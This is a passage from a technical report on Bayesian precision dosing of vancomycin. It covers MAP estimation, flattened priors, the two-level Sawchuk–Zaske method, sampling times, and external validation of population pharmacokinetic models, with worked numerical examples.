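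Residual error is the mismatch between measured levels and the patient's fitted curve. It comes from laboratory error, wrongly recorded times, day-to-day changes in the patient, and the model's simplifications. In Colin and colleagues' model, it combines 21.5% of the predicted level with a constant 1.23 mg/L. At a predicted level of 12.9 mg/L, this gives a standard deviation of about 3 mg/L.

Different models give different starting estimates for the same patient. Mena and colleagues set out the equations of two other adult models, named after their lead researchers, Goti and Llopis. For a 35-year-old man weighing 70 kg with a creatinine of 0.83 mg/dL, the Goti model predicts a clearance of 4.59 L/h and the Llopis model 5.23 L/h, compared with 4.10 L/h from Colin's model. On 2,000 mg a day, the predicted AUC24 values are 436, 382 and 488 respectively. The lowest value, 382, would prompt a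 larger dose before any blood was drawn. *Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin in children* describes a recent Australian model, built from 3,687 levels, that also uses two compartments and kidney maturation.

### Combining the population with a level

Suppose the patient with an expected clearance of 4 L/h reaches steady state, and the measured trough is 18 mg/L instead of the predicted 12.9. To keep the arithmetic short, we fix the volume at 50 L and assume a 30% spread in clearance and a 15% residual error, both on the log scale.

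Matching the measured trough of 18 exactly requires a clearance of 3.18 L/h, which gives an AUC24 of 628 (AUC24 values here use unrounded clearances). But some of the gap between 12.9 and 18 may be measurement error or chance, and a clearance close to 4 L/h was more likely before the level was measured.

Bayes' rule combines the two considerations. The probability of a given clearance, once the level is known, is proportional to its probability in the population multiplied by the probability of seeing that level if the clearance were correct. Both are bell curves on the log scale:

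probability of CL given the level ∝ e^(−[ln(CL ÷ 4)]² ÷ (2 × 0.30²)) × e^(−[ln(18 ÷ predicted trough)]² ÷ (2 × 0.15²))

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the most probable clearance is the one that makes the following sum as small as possible:

[ln(CL ÷ 4)]² ÷ 0.30² + [ln(18 ÷ predicted trough)]² ÷ 0.15²

This is the squared distance from the population value plus the squared distance from the level, each divided by its variance. The clearance that minimises it is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Each additional parameter or level adds a term to the sum. *Predictive Performance of Bayesian Methods to Forecast Vancomycin Concentration* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general version, which works the same way but measures the distances in mg/L instead of logarithms.

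A computer searches for the minimum by trying values. The table shows five of them:

| Clearance (L/h) | Predicted trough (mg/L) | Distance from population | Distance from level | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 12.9 | 0.00 | 4.89 | 4.89 |
| 3.50 | 15.7 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3.27 | 17.3 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 3.18 | 18.0 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| 3.00 | 19.5 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 1.22 |

The MAP estimate of clearance is 3.27 L/h, which gives an AUC24 of 612. The software can now put this clearance back into the curve equation and predict the levels any future dose would produce. This prediction is called an a posteriori forecast.

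#### Why the estimate moves most of the way

The estimate is much closer to 3.18 than to 4 because the measured level determines clearance more precisely than the population data do. Near the solution, a 1% fall in clearance raises the trough by about 1.4%, since more drug accumulates and each dose is eliminated more slowly. A 15% error in the level therefore produces an error of about 11% in clearance, while the population data leave clearance uncertain by 30%.

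The model weights each source by one over its squared uncertainty. The weights are about 88 for the level (1 ÷ 0.106²) and 11 for the population (1 ÷ 0.30²), so the level has 89% of the total. On the log scale, the estimate therefore moves 89% of the way from the population value of 4 to the 3.18 implied by the level.

The same blood sample gives a different estimate if these assumptions change. If the residual error were 30%, the MAP estimate would be 3.43 L/h and the AUC24 would be 583, which is inside the target range instead of above it. A pharmacist can't see this effect unless the program displays the model's error terms.

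Real programs usually estimate volume as well as clearance, and a single level cannot determine both. A clearance of 3.5 L/h with a volume of 72 L also produces a trough of 18. The program uses the population model to favour the pair of values that would be least unusual in a patient. If volume also has a 30% spread in the example, the MAP estimate becomes 3.31 L/h and 53 L, with an AUC24 of 604. How well a level separates clearance from volume depends on when staff draw the blood.

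#### Levels from several days

The standard MAP calculation assumes that the patient's deviation from typical clearance stays the same throughout treatment. The model can adjust for a change in creatinine, but if clearance falls in a way that creatinine doesn't reflect, old levels pull the estimate towards the patient's earlier, higher clearance.

*Optimizing Predictive Performance of Bayesian Forecasting for Vancomycin Concentration* (Guo, van Hest and colleagues, 2020) tested this in 408 intensive-care patients at two Dutch hospitals. Estimated clearance tended to decline over time, even though the model already included creatinine clearance. Standard MAP underpredicted the next level by a median of 3.4% to 11.5%, depending on how many days of earlier levels it used.

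Their alternative, adaptive MAP, processes one day of data at a time. Each day's estimate becomes the centre of the next day's prior (the distribution of plausible values before the new level arrives), so the prior shifts as the patient changes. With this method, median underprediction was between 3.4% and 5.4%. Giving older levels less weight in one combined calculation helped less.

### Flattening the prior

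Some patients fit a population model badly. Hughes and Keizer mention people with fluid overload or unusual muscle mass, whose low or high creatinine can mislead the covariate equations. For such patients software can use a flattened prior, which multiplies the population part of the sum by a weight below 1:

weight × [ln(CL ÷ 4)]² ÷ 0.30² + [ln(18 ÷ predicted trough)]² ÷ 0.15²

With a weight of 0.3, the example patient's clearance becomes 3.21 L/h and the AUC24 becomes 623. Keeping the full weight but widening the population spread from 30% to 55% gives the same result, because 0.30 ÷ √0.3 = 0.55. Reducing the weight makes little difference here because the blood level already had most of the influence.

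Flattening the prior, which gives the population values less weight, can matter more when the model has more parameters to adjust. Hughes and Keizer illustrate this with a hypothetical patient whose level is 15 mg/L at 22 hours. The population model assumes a clearance of 4.1 L/h, MAP estimation lowers it to 3.3, and a flattened prior lowers it to 3.1. The forecasts for 47 hours are 11.4, 16.4 and 18.5 mg/L, respectively, and the actual level is 19 mg/L.

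That patient was invented to show the method at its best. In the real data, Hughes and Keizer tried weights from 0.02 to 1 with three population models, and overall error was lowest at weights between 0.3 and 0.6. A weight of 0.02 improved roughly a quarter to a third of individual forecasts compared with MAP, but it occasionally produced very large errors that made it worse overall. Both work for InsightRX, whose dosing software offers flattened priors, though their results don't favor the more extreme settings.

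Pham and colleagues tested flattening in 110 critically ill children in Hanoi. Smaller weights reduced underprediction, but the typical error stayed at about 40% with every method. A flattened prior can correct the average bias in forecasts without making an individual child's forecast much more reliable.

Flattening the prior, which means giving it less weight, does not always help with other drugs either. In simulations with the antibiotic tobramycin, *Comparing two-sample log-linear exposure estimation with Bayesian model-informed precision dosing of tobramycin* reports that halving the prior's weight raised accuracy from 45.3% to 48.0% with one wrong model but lowered it from 56.3% to 51.7% with another. Klose, Thoma and colleagues (2024) found in *Machine learning-driven flattening of model priors is not universally beneficial* that letting an algorithm decide when to flatten does not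 always help.

Flattening the prior also assumes that the measured level is reliable. Suppose the patient in the worked example has a clearance of 4 L/h, but a nurse draws the "trough" four hours early and records the scheduled time. The level would be about 18 mg/L. MAP with the full prior would give an AUC24 of 612, and the flattened version would give 623, when the true value is 500. The full prior is only slightly more accurate here because the model allows for an ordinary error of 15%, and this error is nearly 40%.

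### Two levels without a population

The two-level method, often called the Sawchuk–Zaske method, uses no data from earlier patients. It is the algebraic method from the 2020 US guideline, shown earlier in this report for doses that enter the blood instantly. Nahari, Alsultan and colleagues (2026) used it for 70 children in Riyadh in *Feasibility of vancomycin AUC24 monitoring using peak and trough concentrations*, and their version also includes the area under the curve during the infusion.

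Suppose the worked patient has a level of 34.0 mg/L one hour after the infusion ends and 18.0 mg/L ten hours later, just before the next dose. The level declines at a rate of 0.0636 per hour, so the true peak, at the end of the infusion, is 36.2 mg/L and the area after the infusion is 287 mg·h/L. The one-hour infusion adds (18.0 + 36.2) ÷ 2 × 1 = 27 mg·h/L, so AUC24 is (27 + 287) × 24 ÷ 12 = 628 mg·h/L. If staff had drawn the trough early, they could have used the same rate of decline to estimate the level at the time of the next dose.

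Nahari and colleagues print a formula for the infusion area that halves only the peak. Using it as printed would add 18 mg·h/L to this patient's AUC24.

The answer depends only on the levels, so an unusual patient poses no special problem. The error from vancomycin's second compartment is also fairly small. For Colin and colleagues' typical adult on 1,000 mg every 12 hours, error-free samples at these times would give an AUC24 of 505, compared with a true value of 488. Taking the earlier sample two hours after the infusion instead of one hour after would give 494.

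However, any error in a level passes directly into the result. If the laboratory reports 30.6 mg/L instead of 34.0, the calculated AUC24 drops from 628 to 588, and the implied volume rises from 50 to 64 L. MAP estimation would treat part of that change as noise. The equations also need steady state and give only static estimates (ContagionLive, 2024).

It is unclear which approach forecasts better. In Pham and colleagues' study, the two-level method underpredicted the next level by about 10% on average and ordinary MAP by about 15%, with similar typical errors. The free online calculator ClinCalc uses Bayesian updating when there is one level but switches to the Sawchuk–Zaske equations when there are two, on the grounds that they are more reliable. That seems too broad, because a population model adds little to two accurate levels taken at steady state but a good deal when the two levels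 are doubtful or come from the first day of treatment.

### Non-parametric models

The models described so far assume that patients' deviations follow a bell curve on the log scale. A non-parametric model drops that assumption and represents the population as a list of possible patients, each with a set of parameter values and a probability. The list can contain two separate clusters, such as fast and slow eliminators, whereas a bell curve would put most people between them.

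Updating the model means recalculating the probabilities. For example, a list might have only four clearances, 2, 3, 4 and 5 L/h, with starting probabilities of 10%, 25%, 40% and 25%. With the same volume, dose and residual error as before, a trough of 18 mg/L raises the probability of 3 L/h to 86%, lowers that of 4 L/h to 14%, and makes the other two negligible. The average AUC24, weighted by the new probabilities, is about 640.

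The difference from 612 comes from the coarse list, which has no entry near 3.27. Practical models use many more points, but their estimates still cannot fall outside the range of the list, whereas a MAP estimate has no such limit. The advantage of a list is that the software can keep several candidate patients and look for a dose that suits all of them reasonably well, rather than one based on a single best guess. BestDose, a program from Children's Hospital Los Angeles, works this way. *Model-Informed Precision Dosing of Antibiotics in Pediatric Patients* (2021) lists it as a research tool, and most of the other programs it reviews as also meant for clinical use.

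## How many levels are enough, and when should they be drawn?

Every extra level requires another needle stick, a nurse's time and a laboratory test. Under the 2020 US guideline, two levels, a peak and a trough, are preferable, but a trough alone may be enough for some patients (Ekkelboom, Hobart and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of Sampling Strategy and Population Model on Bayesian Estimates of Vancomycin*). Whether one level is enough depends partly on when staff draw it, because clearance and volume affect the level by different amounts at different times.

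### What a level reveals at different times

The table shows how much each level would change if the clearance or the volume were 20% higher. It uses the patient from the previous section, who has a clearance of 4 L/h and a volume of 50 L and receives 1,000 mg over one hour every 12 hours.

| Time of sample | Level (mg/L) | Clearance 20% higher | Volume 20% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dose, 1 hour after the infusion | 17.7 | −2% | −15% |
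| First dose, just before the second | 8.0 | −17% | −3% |
| Steady state, 1 hour after the infusion | 28.8 | −12% | −5% |
| Steady state, middle of the interval | 20.9 | −17% | 0% |
| Steady state, trough | 12.9 | −25% | +9% |

One hour after the first infusion, hardly any drug has left the body, so the level reflects the volume of distribution and gives almost no information about clearance. By the time the second dose is due, the level mostly reflects clearance. At steady state, even the peak depends on clearance, because it includes drug left over from earlier doses.

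A larger volume of distribution lowers the peak and raises the trough, and the two effects cancel in the middle of the dosing interval. A level drawn then tracks AUC24, and both fall by 17% when clearance rises by 20%.

We can estimate how much each sample reduces the uncertainty in clearance by assuming, as before, a 30% spread in clearance and volume and a 15% residual error. A steady-state level one hour after the infusion reduces the uncertainty from 30% to about 19%. A mid-interval level or a trough reduces it to about 13%, and a peak and trough together reduce it to a little over 9%, so most of the reduction comes from the first well-timed level. A level just before the second dose is nearly as good as a steady-state trough, reducing the uncertainty to about 14%.

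These figures come from a one-compartment model, and real peaks are harder to interpret because the drug is still spreading into the tissues. In *Optimized sampling to estimate vancomycin drug exposure*, Uster and Wicha (2022) compared sampling times in simulated patients and found that samples within the first 6.5 hours were always preferable, while troughs gave less precise estimates of AUC. This fits the mid-interval result but favors early samples more than the table does, perhaps partly because exposure on the first day, unlike AUC24 at steady state, depends on volume as well as clearance.

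### Levels before steady state

The two-level equations require carefully timed levels, and Nahari and colleagues excluded children whose levels were drawn outside set sampling windows. Bayesian software can use a level drawn at almost any time, including before steady state, if staff record the time correctly.

In *Vancomycin Area under the Concentration-Time Curve Estimation Using Bayesian Modeling*, levels were usable in 30 of 34 assessments (88%) with Bayesian software and 28 of 58 (48%) with equations. Staff in the Bayesian group adjusted doses more than twice as often, although they drew blood at about the same rate. Each assessment took 9.3 minutes with the software, including the time to copy data into it, and 6.8 minutes with equations.

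Flexible timing can also spare patients a separate blood draw. At the Montana hospital where Ekkelboom and colleagues worked, pharmacists could add a vancomycin test to the routine 5 a.m. blood draw, between the usual doses at 9 p.m. and 9 a.m. A laboratory could also use blood left over from another test, if the collection time was reliably recorded.

Early correction matters most in severe infections. According to *Predicting the Area under the Plasma Concentration-Time Curve (AUC)*, between a third and a half of deaths from severe sepsis and septic shock occur within 48 hours of diagnosis.

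Suppose a patient's clearance is 2 L/h instead of the expected 4. Twelve hours after a first dose of 1,000 mg, the model predicts a level of 8.0 mg/L, but the measured level is 12.6. A doctor who read this as an ordinary trough would think it was on target, between 10 and 15. With the volume fixed at 50 L, the MAP estimate of clearance drops to 2.7 L/h, which implies an AUC24 of about 740 on 2,000 mg a day, while the true value is 1,000. The early level prompts a dose reduction before the drug has accumulated, but the population model still pulls the estimate toward the expected clearance, so the patient needs another level soon.

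### One level against two

In many studies, researchers remove one of a patient's two levels and check how much the estimated AUC24 changes. Ekkelboom and colleagues did this for 82 hospital stays of patients with a body mass index of at least 40 kg/m². The one-level estimate was within 20% of the two-level estimate in 97.5% of cases, whichever level they removed.

One of the exceptions was a 41-year-old man whose creatinine had doubled. His levels were 47.1 and 17.8 mg/L, and using both gave an AUC24 48% higher than using the lower one alone. Yet the program rated its fit to the lower level alone as good. Across all the patients, it rated the fit as intermediate or poor in 23% of cases with two levels but in no more than 5% with one. A model can nearly always produce a plausible curve through a single point, so a second level is useful partly because it can show that the model doesn't suit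 the patient.

In less severe obesity, the accuracy of trough-only estimates depended on the program. Chun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Estimation of Vancomycin Exposure and Population Pharmacokinetics in Obese Patients*, analysed 149 pairs of levels from Korean adults, most with a body mass index between 30 and 35. With the trough alone, Capcil gave a median AUC24 11% below the reference value, and individual estimates ranged from 65% below to 38% above. MwPharm's median was 2% below, and its individual estimates ranged from 36% below to 39% above. The *Clinical Practice Guidelines for Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Vancomycin* also report trough-only estimates ranging from 21% too low to 3% too high.

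Chun and colleagues add that one trough is enough to estimate the trough accurately, but this is hardly a test because they had already entered that trough.

Jun, Burgess and colleagues (2026) asked in *AUC You Later* whether different methods would put the same child in the same AUC24 category. They studied 196 children with two steady-state levels and no kidney problems at the start.

| Methods compared | Same category | Mean difference (mg·h/L) | Range of 95% of differences (mg·h/L) |
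|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, two levels and one | 82.7% | 11 | −88 to 110 |
| Equations and Bayesian, two levels each | 84.2% | 27 | −123 to 178 |
| Equations with two levels, Bayesian with one | 73.9% | 16 | −179 to 211 |

Jun and colleagues consider the first two rows reasonable agreement, but about one child in six would move to a different category if staff dropped the second level. Ekkelboom and colleagues' 97.5% looks much better, but they used a looser criterion, agreement within 20%. A 20% margin on either side of 500 covers the whole target range, so two estimates can meet that criterion and still lead to different doses.

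A second level appears more useful in adult intensive care. Dreyse, Salazar and colleagues (2025) drew three levels from each of 36 patients in Santiago, Chile, and entered different combinations into PrecisePK, a commercial Bayesian program (*Vancomycin levels for Bayesian dose-optimization in critical care*). The average absolute error in AUC24 was 27% with no level, 13% with a trough, and 5% with a peak and trough. Adding the third level brought no clear gain.

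#### Forecasting the next level

Predicting a future level is a harder test, because the patient may change before staff draw it. Using 568 samples from critically ill children in Hanoi, Pham and colleagues took one or two levels from one monitoring session to forecast the levels at the next. They tried conventional MAP, flattened priors, and a "weighted-flattened" method in which a machine-learning model set how much weight to give the population prior relative to each child's levels.

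After adjustment for other factors, a trough alone gave about the same typical error as two levels (0.2 percentage points lower, 95% confidence interval 1.3 lower to 0.8 higher). A peak alone increased the error by 5.4 points, which fits the theory that a peak provides less information about clearance. A mid-interval level increased it by 3.5 points, which is harder to explain because these samples were drawn at a median of 4.7 hours, less than an hour before the troughs.

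The weighted-flattened method reduced average underprediction from about 15% to 5%, but it lowered the typical error, which was roughly 40%, by only about 2 percentage points. A second level from the same session didn't solve the problem either, probably because much of the error came from changes in the children between sessions.

*Simulation of Vancomycin Exposure Using Trough and Peak Levels* (Ibe, Ishigo and colleagues, 2023) studied 113 Japanese adults in intensive care. Of those with two levels at the first check, 78% had an AUC24 in the target range at the next, compared with 51% of those with a trough alone. However, patients with two levels typically had their first check a day earlier, and 46% of them had received a loading dose (a larger first dose), compared with 15% of the others. The researchers adjusted for several factors, but not for the loading dose or the timing of the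 first check, and the difference remained (odds ratio 2.89, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 7.84). Earlier correction may therefore account for some of the benefit.

### What counts as the true AUC24?

Nobody can measure AUC24 directly, and most of these studies compare one model-based estimate with another. When both estimates start from the same population model, they can be similar and both be wrong. Ekkelboom and colleagues had results from two models for 44 of their cases, and the models' AUC24 estimates from the same two levels were within 20% of each other in only 59.1% of them. So if a single model gives similar estimates from one level and from two, that is weak evidence that either estimate is accurate.

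Chun and colleagues calculated their reference by fitting a curve to two levels without a population prior, and they describe it as "model-informed" and not as ground truth. Dreyse and colleagues used the trapezoidal rule, which joins measured levels and adds up the area beneath them. This method depends less on a model, but they applied it to the same levels they entered into PrecisePK. An error in a peak would shift both the reference and the peak-and-trough estimate, so some of the close agreement comes from the shared data.

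Studies with many samples per patient provide a better reference. *Are vancomycin trough concentrations adequate for optimal dosing?* (2014) pooled densely sampled data from 47 adults with varying kidney function, and its results support estimating AUC from a trough alone when the population model is good. Ibe and colleagues describe a comparison by Oda and colleagues that was less favourable to using a trough alone, with the reference calculated from eight levels. With 12-hourly dosing, a peak and trough gave the least bias, and a trough alone gave moderate bias. The bias from a trough alone was clearer with 24-hourly dosing, where the trough is further from the peak.

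In *Optimizing Vancomycin Therapy in Critically Ill Children*, Bayesian estimates for 20 children had a median bias of 2.3% and imprecision of 6.2% compared with a trapezoidal AUC24, and 90% were within 20% of it. These results are reassuring about the model's curve, but they don't show how accurate an estimate from one level would be.

### When old levels mislead

In a stable patient, an earlier level helps to average out measurement errors, but when clearance has changed it can hide the change.

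Suppose a patient's first level implies a clearance of 4 L/h, the same as the population value. Three days later, kidney function has declined and a new level implies 2.8 L/h. On 2,000 mg a day, the true AUC24 is now 714. With the weights from the previous section (about 88 for each level and 11 for the population), standard MAP using both levels estimates a clearance of 3.4 L/h and an AUC24 of about 590, just inside the target range. Using only the new level, it estimates an AUC24 of about 690, and the program would recommend a smaller dose.

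Guo and colleagues forecast each level in their intensive-care patients using one to seven days of earlier data. Standard MAP was least biased when it used only the most recent day. Adaptive MAP, which moves the prior after each day, worked best with two days, when the middle half of its errors ran from −7.7% to 7.7%, compared with −15.2% to 11.9% with one day. The comparison is imperfect because the longer histories include only patients with enough levels.

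Guo and colleagues illustrate the benefit of two-day forecasts with a true AUC24 of 480. They say one-day forecasts would range from 382 to 537, and the low end could prompt an unnecessary dose increase. Their own error range puts the low end at 407, which is still on target. The two-day forecasts are more precise, but this example overstates the effect on dosing.

Older levels may be more useful outside intensive care. Guo and colleagues cite a study of general patients in which using more of them improved the forecasts.

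The age of the latest level matters too. In Pham and colleagues' study, each extra day before the next level added 3.2 percentage points to the typical error and 3.3 points to the underprediction. Ibe and colleagues found that patients whose creatinine clearance changed by 20% or more between checks had about a quarter the odds of being on target at the second check, compared with patients whose clearance changed less.

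### How many to draw in practice

For a stable adult, one level is usually enough. A sample drawn between the middle of the dosing interval and the trough, within the first day or two, provides most of the information the software needs. Ekkelboom and colleagues advise a second level when kidney function is changing, the model fits poorly, or the AUC24 is near the edge of the target range.

In critically ill patients, measuring both a peak and a trough early in treatment is worth the extra blood draw, because volume of distribution and clearance are both uncertain. After that, single levels every day or two are probably more useful than occasional pairs, and a 20% change in creatinine clearance is a good reason to draw the next one early. Forecasts should rely mainly on levels from the last day or two unless the software can track changes in clearance.

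Children often need only one level too, but it should not be a peak. If the child clears the drug quickly, the level in a very late sample can be too low to measure. In *Vancomycin AUC24 Estimation for Children with Bayesian Forecasting and First-Order Equations*, Kalliainen, Renko and colleagues (2026) found typical half-lives of three to four hours at a Finnish hospital. Nine troughs were below the laboratory's 3 mg/L limit, seven of them in children on 12-hourly doses. The researchers had to enter 1.5 mg/L for these, so the AUC24 estimates were rough. A mid-interval sample would be more informative for such a child.

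The evidence for newborns is thinner, and Jun and colleagues' study included only 22. Because newborns' clearance can change quickly, repeating a single level makes more sense than relying on one early pair. Blood volume limits how often staff can do this. *Comparison of Antibiotic Sampling Techniques* (Downes, Tam and colleagues, 2021) tested samples of only 20 microlitres in critically ill children. Samples this small could make repeat levels easier if they prove accurate enough for dosing.

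## How accurate are the models, and which one suits which patient?

Someone has to choose a population model before Bayesian software can interpret a blood level. Laas, Metsvaht and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup-based model selection to improve the prediction of vancomycin concentrations*, count more than 70 models for vancomycin and note that the models' predictions vary markedly. External validation, which tests a model on patients whose data were not used to build it, gives an idea of how large the errors will be in practice.

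### Measuring the error

Suppose a model makes five forecasts:

| Patient | Measured level (mg/L) | Forecast (mg/L) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | +10% |
| B | 20 | 15 | −25% |
| C | 12 | 15 | +25% |
| D | 16 | 15.2 | −5% |
| E | 10 | 18 | +80% |

Bias is the average signed error. Here the mean is +17% and the median +10%, so the forecasts are too high on average. A model with a bias near zero can still be inaccurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel, as they do for patients B and C.

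Imprecision is the typical size of the errors, ignoring their sign. The median absolute error is 25% and the mean absolute error is 29%. The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, is 39%. It is larger because squaring gives extra weight to patient E's large error. A root mean square error far above the median absolute error is a sign of a few very bad forecasts.

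Many papers also report the share of forecasts close to the measured level. In the example, two of the five forecasts (40%) are within 20% of the measured level and four (80%) are within 30%.

The percentage error in a level differs from the percentage error in AUC24. In the earlier worked example, a 1% change in the patient's clearance changed the steady-state trough by about 1.4%, so a 25% error in the trough corresponds to an error of roughly 18% in AUC24.

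Error percentages from different papers are not always comparable. Laas and colleagues subtract the forecast from the measured level, so a positive bias in their results means the forecasts were too low. In *Towards precision dosing of vancomycin in patients with allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation*, Wansing, Behrens and colleagues (2025) divide each error by the average of the forecast and the measured level. On that scale, a forecast of double the measured level is an error of +67%, a forecast of half is −67%, and no error can exceed 200%.

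The worst of the 21 models tested had a typical a priori error of 199.6%, meaning its forecasts were about a thousandth of the measured levels. A mistake in the published equations or in recoding them seems a more likely cause than anything about the patients. The largest errors in such comparisons can therefore exaggerate how much reasonable models differ.

### Fitting is easier than forecasting

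Wansing and colleagues studied adults in Hamburg who had received stem cells from a donor. In 106 patients with three troughs each, they predicted the third trough from different amounts of information. The table gives the median absolute error for the Okada model, which was the most accurate forecaster, and for all 21 models.

| Information used | Okada model | All 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Patient characteristics only | 31.6% | 31.6–199.6% |
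| Characteristics and the first level | 23.1% | 23.1–86.6% |
| Characteristics and the second level | 16.8% | 16.8–68.2% |
| Characteristics and both earlier levels | 19.8% | 19.8–53.5% |
| All three levels, including the one predicted | 8.6% | 6.1–37.9% |

The last row measures fit, because the software had already been given the levels it was estimating. The Garreau model fitted best, with an error of 6.1%, but its error more than tripled, to 21.5%, when it forecast the third level from the first two. A paper that reports only fit can therefore overstate how accurately a model forecasts.

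A recent level also improved the forecast more than an old one. With the Okada model, using both levels instead of only the second slightly increased the error, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that old levels can be misleading.

The gap between fit and forecast can be even larger in newborns. In *Bayesian Vancomycin Model Selection for Therapeutic Drug Monitoring in Neonates*, Alrahahleh, Thoma and colleagues (2024) report a relative root mean square error of 6.0% for their best model once the baby's levels were entered, but 38.3% when they used one course of treatment to forecast the next. The 6.0% almost certainly reflects fit to the levels already entered, because the corresponding average absolute error was 0.037 mg/L, far smaller than ordinary laboratory error.

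### What external validations have found

*Towards precision dosing of vancomycin* (Broeker, Nardecchia and colleagues, 2019), the best-known comparison, tested 31 published adult models on 292 hospital patients. For a priori predictions, made without the patient's blood levels, relative bias ranged from −122.7% to 68.0% and relative root mean square error from 44.3% to 136.8%. Models that used both weight and creatinine clearance did best. The Goti model ranked first, with a bias of −4.4%, but even its root mean square error was 44.3%.

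These differences also affect AUC24. Mena and colleagues report that target attainment calculated from AUC24 differed more than threefold across the 31 models. A hospital could therefore change the share of its patients who appear to be on target just by switching models. Patanwala, Spremo and colleagues (2022) make the same point for critically ill patients in *Discrepancies Between Bayesian Vancomycin Models Can Affect Clinical Decisions*.

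A different model performed best in patients on continuous infusion. Uster (2022), in *Novel approaches to improve model-informed precision dosing*, summarises a study with Heus and colleagues that tested 23 models on 923 levels from 169 adults outside intensive care. Bias was less than 0.1 mg/L for the Okada model and less than 1.1 mg/L for the Colin model.

Van Os, O'Jeanson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of a priori forecasts in *Machine Learning-Based Model Selection and Averaging Outperform Single-Model Approaches*. They compared the first recorded level from each of 343,636 adults at 156 US centres with forecasts from six models. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was between 80% and 125% of the measured level, which is 8 to 12.5 mg/L for a level of 10 mg/L.

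| Model | Patients used to build it | Accurate a priori forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Buelga | 215 adults with blood cancers | 35.8% |
| Carreno | 12 adults with obesity | 41.8% |
| Goti (modified) | 1,812 adults, some in intensive care or on dialysis | 45.3% |
| Thomson (modified) | 398 adults | 45.6% |
| Colin | 2,554 people of all ages | 47.0% |
| Hughes | 83 adults with obesity | 49.4% |

The best model's error exceeded this margin in just over half of patients. The top four models were similarly accurate, which suggests that most of the a priori error comes from variation that none of them can predict. The study also excluded levels above 50 mg/L as likely mistakes, but some may have been real levels in patients who were accumulating the drug, for whom an accurate forecast matters a great deal.

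Forecasts are even less accurate in newborns. In *External Evaluation of Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models at Two Clinical Centers*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) tested 18 models on 319 levels from 171 newborns in Shanghai and Suzhou. To pass, a model needed a median error within 15%, a median absolute error of no more than 30%, and more than half of its forecasts within 30% of the measured level. Nine models had an acceptable bias, but none passed when forecasting without a patient's earlier levels, because the median absolute error exceeded 30% in all of them. Two of the 18 failed even though they had been built on parts of the same data. Forecasts improved considerably after one or two levels.

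### Where forecasts fail, and why

#### Critical illness and dialysis

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Vancomycin Population Pharmacokinetic Models in Critically Ill Patients*, found 16 models built in intensive care, only four of which their developers had validated on outside data. They tested three others on 46 levels from 30 patients at a hospital in Shenyang, China. These are a priori results:

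| Model | Intended patients | Levels tested | Mean error | Mean absolute error | Within 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medellín | All intensive-care patients | 46 | +76.6% | 104.8% | 15.2% |
| Kovacevic | Not on continuous dialysis | 31 | −12.4% | 62.2% | 29.0% |
| Udy | On continuous dialysis | 15 | +26.9% | 90.1% | 26.7% |

All three failed the researchers' standard, which required a mean absolute error of at most 30% and at least half of forecasts within 30%.

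The failure is real, but the test was small. The Udy model's 26.7% is four levels out of 15. Some measured levels were also very low, which can make percentage errors large. For the lowest, 2.66 mg/L, a forecast of 8 mg/L would be an error of about 200%, enough to distort the mean in so small a group. The Udy model's median error was close to zero. Xu and colleagues also had too few samples per patient to test any two-compartment model.

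The patients also differed from those used to build the models. About a quarter were on continuous dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood around the clock, but nobody in the Medellín model's original group was. Dialysis can change clearance within hours. In one model from the review, estimated clearance is 2.4 L/h between sessions of an intermittent form of dialysis and at least 5.97 L/h during them. The effect depends on the type of machine, its flow rates and the patient's remaining kidney function. Hospital records often lack these details, so models often can't account for them.

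Forecasts in intensive care can be much better than this when a level is available. *Prospective validation of a model-informed precision dosing tool for vancomycin* (ter Heine, Keizer and colleagues, 2020) compared five suitable models on past patients, then tested the best one on new intensive-care patients at several centres. Given a previous level, its forecasts had a mean error of 8.8% and a relative root mean square error of 19.8%. In *Population Pharmacokinetics and Dosing Simulation of Vancomycin Administered by Continuous Injection*, a French model for continuous infusion also kept its low bias and acceptable precision at a second hospital.

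#### Very low creatinine

Muscle produces creatinine and the kidneys remove it, so a low blood level can mean either fast removal or little muscle. Some critically ill patients clear drugs unusually fast because inflammation and intravenous fluids increase blood flow through the kidneys. Others have lost muscle during a long illness. Patients in these two groups can have the same creatinine level but very different vancomycin clearance.

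Consider a 60-year-old man who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 0.8 mg/dL. The Cockcroft–Gault formula, which most adult models use, gives a creatinine clearance of 97 mL/min. If he loses muscle and his creatinine falls to 0.4, the formula gives 194 mL/min, even if his kidneys haven't changed. The Kovacevic model calculates vancomycin clearance as:

CL = 0.024 × creatinine clearance + 1.93

The model's clearance estimate rises from 4.26 to 6.60 L/h, which raises the daily dose for an AUC24 of 500 from about 2,130 to 3,300 mg. If the patient's true clearance is still 4.26 L/h, the larger dose produces an AUC24 of about 774.

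Developers sometimes limit such errors with a cap. Van Os and colleagues capped creatinine clearance at 150 mL/min in the Thomson model. The same cap here would reduce the dose to about 2,770 mg and the AUC24 to 649, but it would underdose a patient whose clearance really is above 150 mL/min. The original Goti model used a different adjustment, rounding low creatinine up to 1 mg/dL in patients aged 65 or over, but removing that rule improved its forecasts.

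#### Creatinine tests in newborns

The laboratory method matters too. The older Jaffe test reads higher than the enzymatic test, and several of the newborn models convert between them like this:

Jaffe value = (enzymatic value + 0.12) ÷ 1.05, in mg/dL

An enzymatic creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL in an adult corresponds to a Jaffe value of 1.26, which is 5% higher, while 0.30 mg/dL in a newborn corresponds to 0.40, which is 33% higher. In a model where clearance is inversely proportional to Jaffe creatinine, entering the newborn's enzymatic value unconverted would overestimate clearance by a third. The creatinine method was described for only 10 of the 18 models in Liu, Wen and colleagues' review. Before choosing models for their own patients, Kalliainen and colleagues tried three versions of one published children's model, each of which handled creatinine differently.

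#### Obesity and youth

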